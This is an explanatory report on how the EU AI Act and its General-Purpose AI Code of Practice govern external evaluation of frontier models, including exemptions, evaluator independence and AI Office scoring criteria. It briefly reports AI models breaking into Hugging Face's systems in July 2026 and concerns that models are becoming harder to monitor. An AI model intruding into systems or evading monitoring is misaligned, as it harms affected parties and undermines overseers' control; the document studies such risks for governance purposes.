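# External evaluator access under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI

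## What the AI Act requires and where outside evaluators come in

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its provisions concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers the general-purpose models that many of these products run on, including the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies that offer the most capable of these models in the EU must test them for dangerous abilities and reduce the risks they find.

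External evaluator access covers who from outside the company takes part in that testing, when they do so, and what the company must give them. Without outside evaluators, a provider (the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market) designs the tests, interprets the results and decides on the release. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three nonprofits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, have complained to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves. Outside evaluators are one remedy, but the Act itself contains very little about them. Nearly all the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025, which companies are free not to sign.

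### Which models the strictest rules cover

Article 3(63), reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* page, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before market release. It includes little that an engineer can measure, so the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of these models, uses a rule of thumb. According to the law firm Steptoe, a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

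The strictest tier covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk ("models" for short). Under Article 51, a model falls into this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Steptoe takes to mean that it is at least as capable as the leading models of the day, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Because capability is hard to measure, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the AI Office's figure for an ordinary general-purpose model. A provider can argue against the presumption. The Commission can also change the threshold as the technology advances, but the July 2026 version on the European Commission's *Article 51* page still has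 the original number.

Article 3(65), which appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, defines systemic risk as a risk specific to a model's high-impact capabilities that significantly affects the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model. Because the definition ties the risk to what the model can do, much of the argument over access concerns whether evaluators see a model's full capabilities.

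The Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (amended text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). Providers who publish a model's weights under a free licence are exempt from some documentation duties, but this exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 53*).

### What Article 55 demands

Article 55(1) gives providers of these models four duties:

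- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and document that testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
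- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The AI Act does not settle who does the testing. Under recital 114, providers should carry out adversarial testing, as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing. Recitals explain the lawmakers' aims and help courts read the law, but they create no duties of their own. Annex XI, which lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain, similarly refers to "internal and/or external" adversarial testing.

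So a provider that tested a model entirely in-house could comply with the letter of Article 55. The words "state of the art" leave some room for a stricter reading, though. If outside testing became standard practice among the leading developers, a provider that avoided it might struggle to show that its own evaluations were state of the art. But the provider's lawyers could readily dispute this reading by citing the recital.

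### How the Code makes outside evaluation the default

Article 56 provides for codes of practice that spell out the duties in more detail. Thirteen independent experts drew up the code for general-purpose AI, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025); the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among them. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter is only for the few companies whose models fall in the strictest tier. It contains the rules on outside evaluators, and "the Code" usually means this chapter when the subject is testing.

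A company that signs it (a signatory) writes a Framework, a standing document that sets out how the company will assess and limit systemic risks across its models. For each model, it gives the AI Office a Model Report covering the model's risks, tests and safeguards. Before placing a model on the market, it does a full risk assessment: it identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

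Signatories have some freedom in deciding which risks a model poses, but they must always assess four. The Code calls these the specified systemic risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model helps someone to cause an attack or accident with such materials.
- **Loss of control:** people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
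- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

Model evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can do, tends to do or causes, are part of the analysis step. The Code goes well beyond the Act on these evaluations. Signatories commit to having independent external evaluators test the model in addition to their own staff, unless one of the Code's exceptions applies. An evaluator is independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. The Act alone does not require a provider to explain why it keeps its testing in-house, but a signatory must justify doing so under one of the exceptions.

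The commitment on external evaluators applies to the full assessment. Between full assessments, signatories also run lighter-touch evaluations at points they choose in advance, for instance after a certain amount of training compute. These need not meet the standards in the Code's Appendix 3, which include the rule on external evaluators. A model can therefore go through most of its development before any external evaluator sees it.

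### What signing is worth in law

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. A provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. According to the Commission's official page for the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than providers who prove compliance in other ways.

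Under the Code's first objective, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory could in principle follow every measure in the Code and still be in breach of Article 55. A provider that met a harmonised standard, by contrast, would gain a legal presumption of conformity. A signatory that skips an external evaluation without a valid exception breaks a commitment and loses its easiest way to prove compliance, but its legal duty is still the one in Article 55, and the Commission would have to judge it against that.

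Article 55 applies equally to providers that do not sign the Code. They must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Act does not list which means are adequate, so it is unclear whether a non-signatory could satisfy the Commission without outside evaluators.

### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and smaller firms. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, so it has the same commitments on outside evaluation as OpenAI or Google but must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way.

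The European Commission's list had 28 names in April 2026. By September, eight were gone and one, AI Studio Delta, had joined, leaving 21. None of the eight, which included Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, was a known developer of frontier models, so the reach of the safety chapter hardly changed. Most of the 21 probably have no model in the strictest tier either, so the chapter has no practical effect on them yet.

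Meta is the most prominent developer not to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced the decision in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act (Euronews, 2025). Meta has since accepted a different EU code, on transparency about AI-made content (De Biase, 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*), but that code has no bearing on model evaluations. TechInformed found no China-based company on the first list of signatories, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were still absent in September 2026.

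### When the rules apply, and what changed in 2026

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025 (European Commission, 2024), but Article 111(3) gives providers of models already on the market by then until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. They include evaluating models, restricting access to the EU market and fining providers up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In the year between, the Commission could not penalise providers for neglecting their duties under Article 55.

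The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those powers began. It mainly postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems and reduces paperwork for smaller companies. It does not change the classification of models in Article 51, the duties in Article 55, the articles on the Commission's powers over models, or either of the August dates.

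The amendment to Article 56(6) changed the standing of codes of practice. Under the old text, which the Future of Life Institute has kept online, the AI Office and the Board assessed codes together, and the Commission could approve a code by a formal act and give it "general validity" within the Union. Under the new text, the Commission assesses codes, taking utmost account of the Board's opinion, and can no longer grant general validity. Signatories notice no difference because the Commission had already found the Code adequate, but the change removes one possible way of raising the Code above its voluntary status.

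The amendment also widened the AI Office's authority over AI systems built by the same company or corporate group as the underlying model. The AI Office may now appoint independent external experts and auditors to help it supervise these systems. This power covers products such as chatbots and is separate from the rules on evaluating the underlying models. Lawmakers also added an instruction to give the AI Office adequate resources for enforcement, subject to the EU's normal budget procedure.

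### Three ways for an outsider to reach a model

A provider can engage external evaluators before release. The Code makes this external evaluation the default, and it forms part of the full risk assessment. The provider chooses evaluators who meet the Code's criteria and arranges their access.

A provider can give outside researchers access to a model as part of post-market monitoring, the Code's term for gathering information about a model's risks once it is on the market. The researchers can look for problems that earlier tests missed.

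Under Article 92, the Commission may also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. The provider does not choose these experts. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that obstructing a model evaluation "is finable on its own".

Access before release and researchers' access afterwards are both commitments under the Code, so they apply only to signatories. The Act itself allows the Commission to evaluate models from any provider, including Meta and the Chinese developers. The Commission may choose never to order an evaluation, but a signatory must decide whether it needs external evaluators each time it does a full assessment. For most models, outsiders' access will therefore depend first on how a signatory interprets its commitments, especially whether it believes an exception allows it to go without external evaluators.

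## Deciding whether an outside evaluation is required

Under Appendix 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025), a signatory about to release a model must have outside evaluators test it unless one of two exceptions applies. The similar-model exception applies if the new model is no riskier than one the signatory has already accepted as safe. The failed-search exception applies if the signatory searched early for evaluators but failed to appoint any.

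The signatory has to decide this separately for each systemic risk. The same model may need outside testers for cyber offence, fall under the similar-model exception for harmful manipulation, and go without them for a third risk because no suitable ones were available.

The question arises again after release, because a signatory must repeat the full assessment when it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or a large jump in capabilities. It must generally also repeat the assessment at least every six months for its most capable models, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model will replace them within a month. It can reuse work that is still appropriate, including earlier outside tests.

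### Which risks count

Signatories must always assess the four specified risks. Even a signatory that thinks its model could never help anyone build a weapon must assess that risk, and the presumption of outside testing applies to that assessment.

Any other risk counts only if the signatory identifies it through the process in Measure 2.1. The signatory first lists risks that the model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must draw on a set of examples that includes discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to democratic processes and child sexual abuse material. It must also consider past incidents, what it knows about similar models and any relevant information from the AI Office. It then checks each risk against the Act's definition of systemic risk, including the requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities.

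Many risks can be excluded at that last step. Suppose a model tends to rank job applicants from some backgrounds too low. One signatory might reason that older and weaker models have the same bias, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, and take it off the list. No outsider would then have to test for it. Another might reason that only the best models are good enough for employers to use on millions of applications, and keep the risk on the list. The signatory makes this choice, though the Code calls for good faith in cases of doubt and the Model Report must describe how the signatory identified its risks.

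The European Commission names risks to fundamental rights among the systemic risks that providers must assess, but companies' documents have a different emphasis. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also the public summary of its Framework under the Code, names the four specified risks as its key categories. Rights groups had campaigned for a longer compulsory list, which mattered in practice because outside testing is presumed for specified risks, while other risks depend on the provider's judgement.

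### The similar-model exception

AI companies release many variants of their models, often smaller and cheaper ones. Having outsiders evaluate each variant would take time and might reveal little if a stronger related model had already passed. The similar-model exception therefore compares the new model with a "safe reference model". It is narrower than the exemptions in the Code's third draft.

A model can serve as the reference for a given risk under three conditions:

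1. It reached the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has since gone through a full assessment in which its risks came out as acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
2. The signatory knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

Under the first condition, a model from before July 2025 can become a reference without a full assessment under the Code. A new model can therefore skip outside evaluation because it resembles an old one that no outsider ever tested. This probably matters less each year, since a leading company's new flagship will usually outscore anything from mid-2025, but it still helps smaller models. For newer references, the AI Office must have received the Model Report but need not have approved it.

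The second condition mostly limits signatories to their own models. The Code assumes that a signatory knows its own models, but it assumes this about another company's model only if the signatory has everything needed to assess it fully, including its parameters (the numbers that training produces). A competitor's closed model would therefore almost never qualify.

Once it has a reference, the signatory compares the new model with it, and there are again three conditions:

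1. After identifying the risks, the signatory foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. On every relevant lightweight benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks that is quick to run), the new model scores no higher than the reference, give or take a negligible margin of error. The benchmarks must be at least state of the art. The signatory may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
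3. No known difference between the two, for example in architecture, access to tools or safeguards, could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is materially higher.

Because measurements are noisy and knowledge of the reference may be incomplete, the signatory must also build in a "sufficiently wide safety margin". The Code gives no number for it.

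The text leaves open whether a model that used the exception can become the reference for the next one. If so, a company could release a chain of models, each only slightly more capable than the last, until the newest was much more capable than the one outsiders tested. The better reading is probably that it cannot. A reference model from after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and elsewhere in the same appendix Samwald and colleagues describe exempted models as still having parts of that assessment to complete. But a company could argue that an exemption under the Code is part of the assessment process, and that a model which used one has therefore completed it.

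A reference model can lose its status, for instance if new evidence suggests that its risks were never acceptable. The signatory then has six months either to find another reference for the models that relied on it or to treat those models as subject to the whole Code, including any requirements it had skipped for them. This rule does not require the signatory to withdraw the models during those six months, but the signatory would have to act if the same evidence showed that their own risks were unacceptable.

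### An invented example: 61% and 71%

Suppose a company's reference model answered 62% of the questions on a biology benchmark correctly. The company now wants to release two new models. Model A scores 61% and Model B scores 71%. These figures are invented.

Model A passes on this benchmark, but the company still needs results on the other relevant benchmarks, because the specified risk also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear harm. It must also make sure that the 61% score reflects what the model can do. The Code's testing standards call for serious efforts to bring out a model's full abilities, so a low score caused by the model refusing to answer would be weak evidence of its limits.

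Chance can also affect the scores. If the benchmark has 200 questions, and each score is treated as an independent sample, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between Model A and the reference runs from about 10 points lower to 9 points higher. With 2,000 questions, it runs from about 4 points lower to 2 points higher. A company that took the safety margin seriously would want the longer benchmark, or a wider gap, before concluding that Model A was no more capable.

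Even with a convincing score, Model A could still fail to qualify for the exemption if it differed from the reference model in ways the score didn't reflect. For example, the reference model might run only on the company's servers, while Model A will be free to download, so users could remove its safeguards. Model A might also be able to operate laboratory software.

Model B scores nine points above the reference, which is hard to call negligible. The company might argue that the gain is minor and adds no material risk, for example because the extra correct answers are all textbook facts. Arguing measurement error would not help much, because the safety margin is meant to make uncertainty count against the exemption. Model B therefore needs outside evaluators for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, unless the company looks for them and finds none. It might still be exempt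 for harmful manipulation if it was no more persuasive than the reference. Model A might need outside testers for cyber offence if it was better than the reference at finding software flaws.

The comparison is also between single versions of models. If the company gave vetted biologists a version of Model A that refused fewer requests, the exemption for the ordinary version would not automatically cover it. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* calls such arrangements trusted access programmes. They can materially change a model's biological risk profile, but GovAI, a research organisation, found that evaluations have largely focused on standard external deployment and covered such programmes less consistently.

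### The failed-search exception

A signatory can also go without outside evaluators if it fails to appoint qualified ones "despite using early search efforts" and promptly notifying those it identifies. The Code's example of an early search is a public call open for 20 business days. In a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, the Future of Life Institute (2025) says the exception applies when a company cannot secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. The Code is a little stricter because the search must also be early, so a thorough search that began a week before release would not qualify.

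The Code treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. If the public call and the evaluation run one after the other, they take about eight weeks, not counting contract negotiations. A signatory that started with less time than that would struggle to argue that it had left room for an evaluation. However, the Code sets no deadline and gives the public call only as an example.

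A signatory that relies on this exception must take account of the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each specified risk, its Framework has to define measurable tiers, usually levels of capability, and it must leave a safety margin when it applies them. Suppose the company in the example above had promised stronger safeguards for any model that scored 75% on the biology benchmark, and normally left a margin of three points. Model B, at 71%, would be just under the resulting limit of 72%. If the company could not find an outside evaluator and widened the margin to five points, the limit would fall to 70%, and the company would have to add the safeguards before releasing Model B.

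But the company decides how much to widen the margin. The Code sets no minimum, so a signatory could probably barely widen it, at least until the AI Office objected. The exception also doesn't address evaluators who turn down a job because the fee is too low or the terms are too restrictive. How easily a signatory can claim that no suitable evaluator was available also depends on who counts as qualified. The AI Office has held a workshop and published a report on that question.

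Under Measure 7.4, point 2, a signatory that used no external evaluator must justify in its Model Report how it met the conditions for one of the exceptions. Read literally, this applies only if *no* evaluator was involved, so a signatory that hired one for cyber offence but failed to find one for harmful manipulation might claim that it did not have to explain the lack of an evaluator for manipulation. The similar-model exception has a separate rule that requires a justification whenever a signatory relies on it, but the failed-search exception has no such rule. The literal reading may fail in a dispute, since the Code asks signatories to interpret it in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

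### Can a provider be trusted to judge its own exemption?

One objection to both exceptions is that the company that wants to release the model also decides whether it needs outside testing. Martino Lena (2026) makes a broader version of this objection in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. Providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and Martino Lena argues that nobody holds providers accountable for these choices or compels them to disclose them as choices.

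The exemptions partly address that, because a signatory has to explain why it qualifies for one. The Model Report must show how both the reference model and the new model meet their conditions. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. It also gets the results of the relevant evaluations and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, and it can ask for more. If asked, signatories must also provide evidence of the key decisions in their risk assessment.

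How well this works depends on what the AI Office does with the information it receives. A signatory does not need the Office's approval for an exemption before releasing the model, and its Model Report is due only by the time of release. If the Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can submit an interim report at release and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report must cover whether and how external evaluators' input informed the decision to proceed, but the justification for not using them can wait for the full report. The public may see nothing, since signatories need not publish a summary of the Model Report for a similarly safe or safer model.

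The AI Office can check some of the conditions more easily than others. Somebody could rerun the benchmarks to check whether a comparison was inflated or selective. It is much harder to show that a company should have foreseen a new route to harm, or that a difference was material. For example, Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the concern that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Such a model could match its reference model on every benchmark and still carry a greater risk of loss of control. Uuk also describes an open letter in which nonprofits and researchers call for the EU to build its own capacity to verify providers' claims, including their evaluation results. Without that capacity, the AI Office would be judging an exemption mainly on the provider's own account.

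Companies could also reduce the problem by choosing their benchmarks and safety margin before they see a new model's scores. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote an example framework for companies to adapt (METR, 2025). It has a separate section on similarly safe or safer models, though the Code does not expressly require one.

### Models that never leave the company

The full assessment, with its presumption of outside testing, is due before a company places a model on the EU market. The law firm Freshfields explains that Article 3(9) defines this as the company's first commercial release of the model, even if it is free. A model that only the company's own staff use seems to fall outside this definition.

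The Commission reads the law more broadly. Under its *General FAQ*, the rules also cover models used in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. According to the law firm Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, the Act generally does not cover a purely internal model if neither condition applies. The Commission's guidelines for providers are not legally binding, but the Commission has said they will guide its enforcement.

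Under this test, an unreleased model that screens job applicants in Paris is clearly covered, because it affects people's rights. A model that a company uses to do AI research is harder to classify. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies this as one of the most consequential uses of internal models. The company could argue that its customers buy a different, finished model. A critic could reply that the internal model was essential to that product if it did much of the work of building it.

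Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), the memorandum on which Apollo's page is based, examines four readings of Article 2(1) that would cover internal models. It then considers objections to those readings, especially the exception for scientific research and development.

Whether the rules cover in-house models became a more pressing question in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that a research model for internal use only had "the broadest confirmed role in the incident", and warns companies not to assume that such models are out of scope.

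If a model's internal use counts as placing it on the market, a signatory must complete the full assessment first, with outside evaluators for each risk unless an exception applies. If it does not, Appendix 3.5 does not require outside evaluators. The signatory must still run lighter-touch evaluations during development, and it may not continue developing or using a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, but its own staff can do all the testing. However, the Code generally treats "the model" as including its most advanced versions, so a signatory probably cannot leave a stronger in-house version of a product out of the product's assessment.

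### Providers that have not signed

The presumption of outside testing and the two exceptions do not apply to a company such as Meta, which does not have to advertise for evaluators or find a reference model before testing a model entirely in-house.

A company that has not signed the Code and used no outside evaluators should still expect to explain why its own testing was good enough, because, according to GovAI, the Code informs how the Commission assesses non-signatories' alternative approaches. The company could borrow the reasoning of the similar-model exception and argue that its new model was no more dangerous than an older one, but it would first have to persuade the Commission that this kind of comparison was adequate. A non-signatory has also made no commitment to send the AI Office a Model Report at release, so the AI Office may have to request documents before it learns that no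 outsider tested the model.

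## Choosing evaluators who qualify

A signatory that cannot use either exception needs an independent outside evaluator who is adequately qualified for the risk in question. The signatory can choose the evaluator without the AI Office's advance approval. Under Measure 7.4, it justifies its choice in the Model Report, based on the Code's qualification criteria. If the AI Office later disagrees with the choice, the signatory may have broken its commitment even though an outsider tested the model.

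The AI Office has reason to avoid criteria so loose that a signatory could hire a consultant who gets most of their work from it. It also has reason to avoid very strict criteria, because hardly anyone would qualify and signatories could more often use the exception for failing to find a qualified evaluator.

### What "independent external" means

In the Code's glossary, Samwald and colleagues use the term "independent external" for a natural or legal person with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also be otherwise free from the signatory's control when it reaches conclusions or makes recommendations.

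A natural person is an individual and a legal person is an organisation, so a signatory could appoint a single freelance expert. But a freelancer who earned most of their income from that signatory would probably be financially dependent on it.

Management dependence is the easiest kind to recognise. An evaluator would not qualify if the signatory appointed its directors or could give its staff orders. Operational dependence concerns what an evaluator needs for its daily work. An organisation that borrowed its engineers and offices from the signatory would probably not qualify either. Needing the signatory's help to access the model can't count as operational dependence, because nobody outside the company can test an unreleased model without that help, and the Code obliges the signatory to give it.

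The glossary does not define "associates". In company law, the word usually means a firm in which another firm has a significant stake without controlling it. Under that meaning, an evaluator that relied on money from a firm in which the signatory held such a stake would be dependent on an associate of the signatory. It is less clear whether a firm that holds a stake in the signatory also counts as an associate, for example a cloud company that owns a large minority share of the signatory and also pays the evaluator.

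Freedom from control must include contractual safeguards and suitable conflict of interest policies, because the definition introduces them with "including", and under the glossary whatever follows that word is the minimum. An evaluator that took no money from the signatory would still not qualify if it had no conflict of interest policy. The contract might bar the signatory from editing the findings or from withholding payment because of them. The definition protects how evaluators reach their conclusions but does not mention their right to publish them.

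The Code defines independence more broadly than the industry's own literature does. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, lists "methodological independence" alongside specialist expertise as something external assessors can offer. An evaluator that designed all its own tests but could not survive without its only customer would have methodological independence, yet it would not meet the Code's definition.

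### Competitors, former employees and job offers

The definition covers only ties to the signatory whose model is being evaluated. A firm wholly owned by Anthropic could evaluate OpenAI's models without depending on OpenAI, although it would have a motive to exaggerate the risks of a rival's product.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the same gap in AEF-1, a voluntary standard for independent third-party evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluator organisations that the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator and requires the evaluator to disclose any competitor's equity stake in it, but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator.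 Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as one of its assessors in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but even if it did, Goodfire could still meet the Code's definition when evaluating OpenAI.

AEF-1 is also less demanding than the Code about an evaluator's ties to the company it evaluates. It rules out only control by that company, while the Code rules out dependence on it. An evaluator that got 80% of its income from one company might make all its own decisions and still have to close if that company left. A completed AEF-1 checklist could therefore help show that an evaluator has a conflict of interest policy, but it would not prove independence under the Code.

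The Code handles the ties of individual staff mainly through those policies, and it does not explain what makes a policy "suitable". AEF-1 includes a question on whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the provider or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman objects that this misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still "No". Some rules in other fields cover past ties. The scientific journal *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper as relevant. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology also count ties to competitors, and a panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations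 it affects.

Barring everyone who had worked for a leading developer in the past four years might leave too few evaluators, since many people learn to test the newest models at those companies. Disclosure excludes no one and lets readers judge the conflict of interest for themselves.

However, evaluators have rarely disclosed this information. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier AI systems from 2023 to early 2025, giving 0 for no information on a topic, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. (Anka Reuel was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code.) The lowest average score, 0.15, was for "integrity", which covers how a company selected its auditors and who paid them. Only three reports, all from developers, scored above zero on integrity. The seven from METR, Apollo Research and government AI safety institutes scored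 zero. Twelve of the 20 reports gave details of the auditors' expertise, but only three described their background. All 20 reports predate the Code and AEF-1, so practice may have improved since.

### The three qualifications

Under Appendix 3.5, an independent evaluator is adequately qualified if it:

1. has significant expertise in the field of the systemic risk, and is also skilled and experienced in evaluating models;
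2. has appropriate internal and external information security protocols;
3. has agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if it needs access to any.

The first requirement is both knowledge of the risk and skill in testing AI models. A virologist who has never tested a model meets only part of it, as does a machine learning engineer who knows nothing about pathogens. An organisation can put the two on the same team, but an individual evaluator needs both kinds of knowledge. The expertise must also match the risk, so a firm that specialises in breaking into computer networks might qualify to evaluate cyber offence but not harmful manipulation. A signatory may therefore need several evaluators for one model.

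Appendix 3.4 lists credentials that indicate technical expertise or knowledge of the field. They apply to all evaluation teams, including the signatory's own:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk;
- having designed an evaluation method for the risk that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years of work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from study or from a neighbouring field.

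These credentials are alternatives, and they are only indicative, so a team could probably show its competence another way. The allowance for new fields matters most for loss of control, which few people have studied for long. Outside evaluators still need the experience that Appendix 3.5 requires, whatever their credentials. A PhD in microbiology, for example, would count towards expertise in biological risk but would not show that its holder could evaluate a model.

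A new organisation can probably rely on its staff's experience from earlier jobs to qualify, though this is unclear. The skill belongs to the people who run the tests, and not counting their earlier work would keep new evaluators out of the market.

The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so how much security is appropriate depends on what the evaluator handles. An evaluator who works with a helpful-only version, which has few or no safety refusals, might produce usable instructions for a weapon and would need strong protection for the results. An evaluator who only sends questions to the version that the public will use needs much less. Demanding the same security from both would be hard to justify under the definition. But the signatory makes the first judgement, and it could turn away an evaluator known for harsh reports by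 calling its security inadequate.

An evaluator who can do the work without seeing commercial secrets need not sign a confidentiality agreement to qualify. The Code lets signatories rely on evaluators' own assurances that they have enough staff. It has no similar rule for expertise or security, which suggests that signatories should check those themselves. Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for help finding and supporting evaluators.

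### The AI Office's scoring system

The AI Office began publicly working out more detailed criteria in summer 2026. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, gave experts nine days to apply for a workshop on the qualifications and independence of external evaluators. The Commission selected applicants for their experience with high-quality evaluations of models and systemic risks, or for their record of influential writing on how to govern AI through such evaluations.

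Experts from 19 of the 20 organisations the AI Office chose took part in the online workshop on 15 July, where the AI Office presented a proposal for the requirements. According to the European Commission, the aim was to develop and communicate all or part of a system for scoring external evaluators on qualification and independence. The participants suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. Their feedback was positive overall, but they raised questions and concerns. The AI Office answered them at the workshop and in a written report published on 21 October 2026.

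The AI Office had looked for experienced evaluators, so some participants were probably organisations that would themselves receive scores. Their participation gave the office practical advice and gave established evaluators a chance to shape the criteria that newcomers will have to meet.

A scoring system suits the qualifications better than it suits independence, because evaluators can have more or less expertise, but the Code's definition of independence allows no dependence. If the AI Office scores independence by degrees, it needs a threshold below which an evaluator counts as dependent. The European Commission's page on the workshop describes evaluators as free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational "influence". Read literally, that is stricter than the Code, since a customer can influence an evaluator that does not depend on it.

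The legal weight of the October report is uncertain. Under recital (i) of the Code, signatories accept that its safety chapter is to be read in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act, so formal guidance on evaluators would affect what they have promised. But the European Commission presents the report as the AI Office's current views, which may change as the field develops. A signatory could reasonably argue that a workshop report is not yet guidance, though it would be unwise to ignore the views of the body that will assess its compliance.

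The AI Office is already building on the July criteria for a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outsiders get employee-like access for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for the workshop, dated 27 November 2026, refers to the criteria as a "baseline" and asks how evaluators could get credit for past work that confidentiality agreements prevent them from showing. Ordinary external evaluators have this problem too, because much of their experience may come from unpublished tests of unreleased models.

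None of this is an official list of approved evaluators. The AI Office has a Network of Evaluators, but its members joined by consenting at workshops in December 2024 and April 2025. In the June call, the European Commission also said the workshop would not cover the requirements for the scientific panel under Article 68 or for experts it appoints under Article 92. Someone who qualifies for one of those roles does not automatically qualify as a signatory's external evaluator, or vice versa.

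### Does a fee create financial dependence?

The hardest part of the definition to apply is the requirement that an evaluator have "no financial dependence" on the signatory. For example, the Code does not directly specify whether a non-profit with an annual budget of €3 million meets this requirement if it charges the signatory €150,000 for each test.

The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a different part of the Code, Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It looks at the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rules. The same methods can be applied to the non-profit's fee.

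In ordinary language, depending on someone means needing them. If the non-profit does one test a year for the signatory, the fee is 5% of its budget. It could manage without the money, so this arrangement looks acceptable. If it does ten, the fees come to €1.5 million, half its budget, and losing the signatory would probably mean dismissing staff. That looks like dependence, but the Code sets no numerical threshold.

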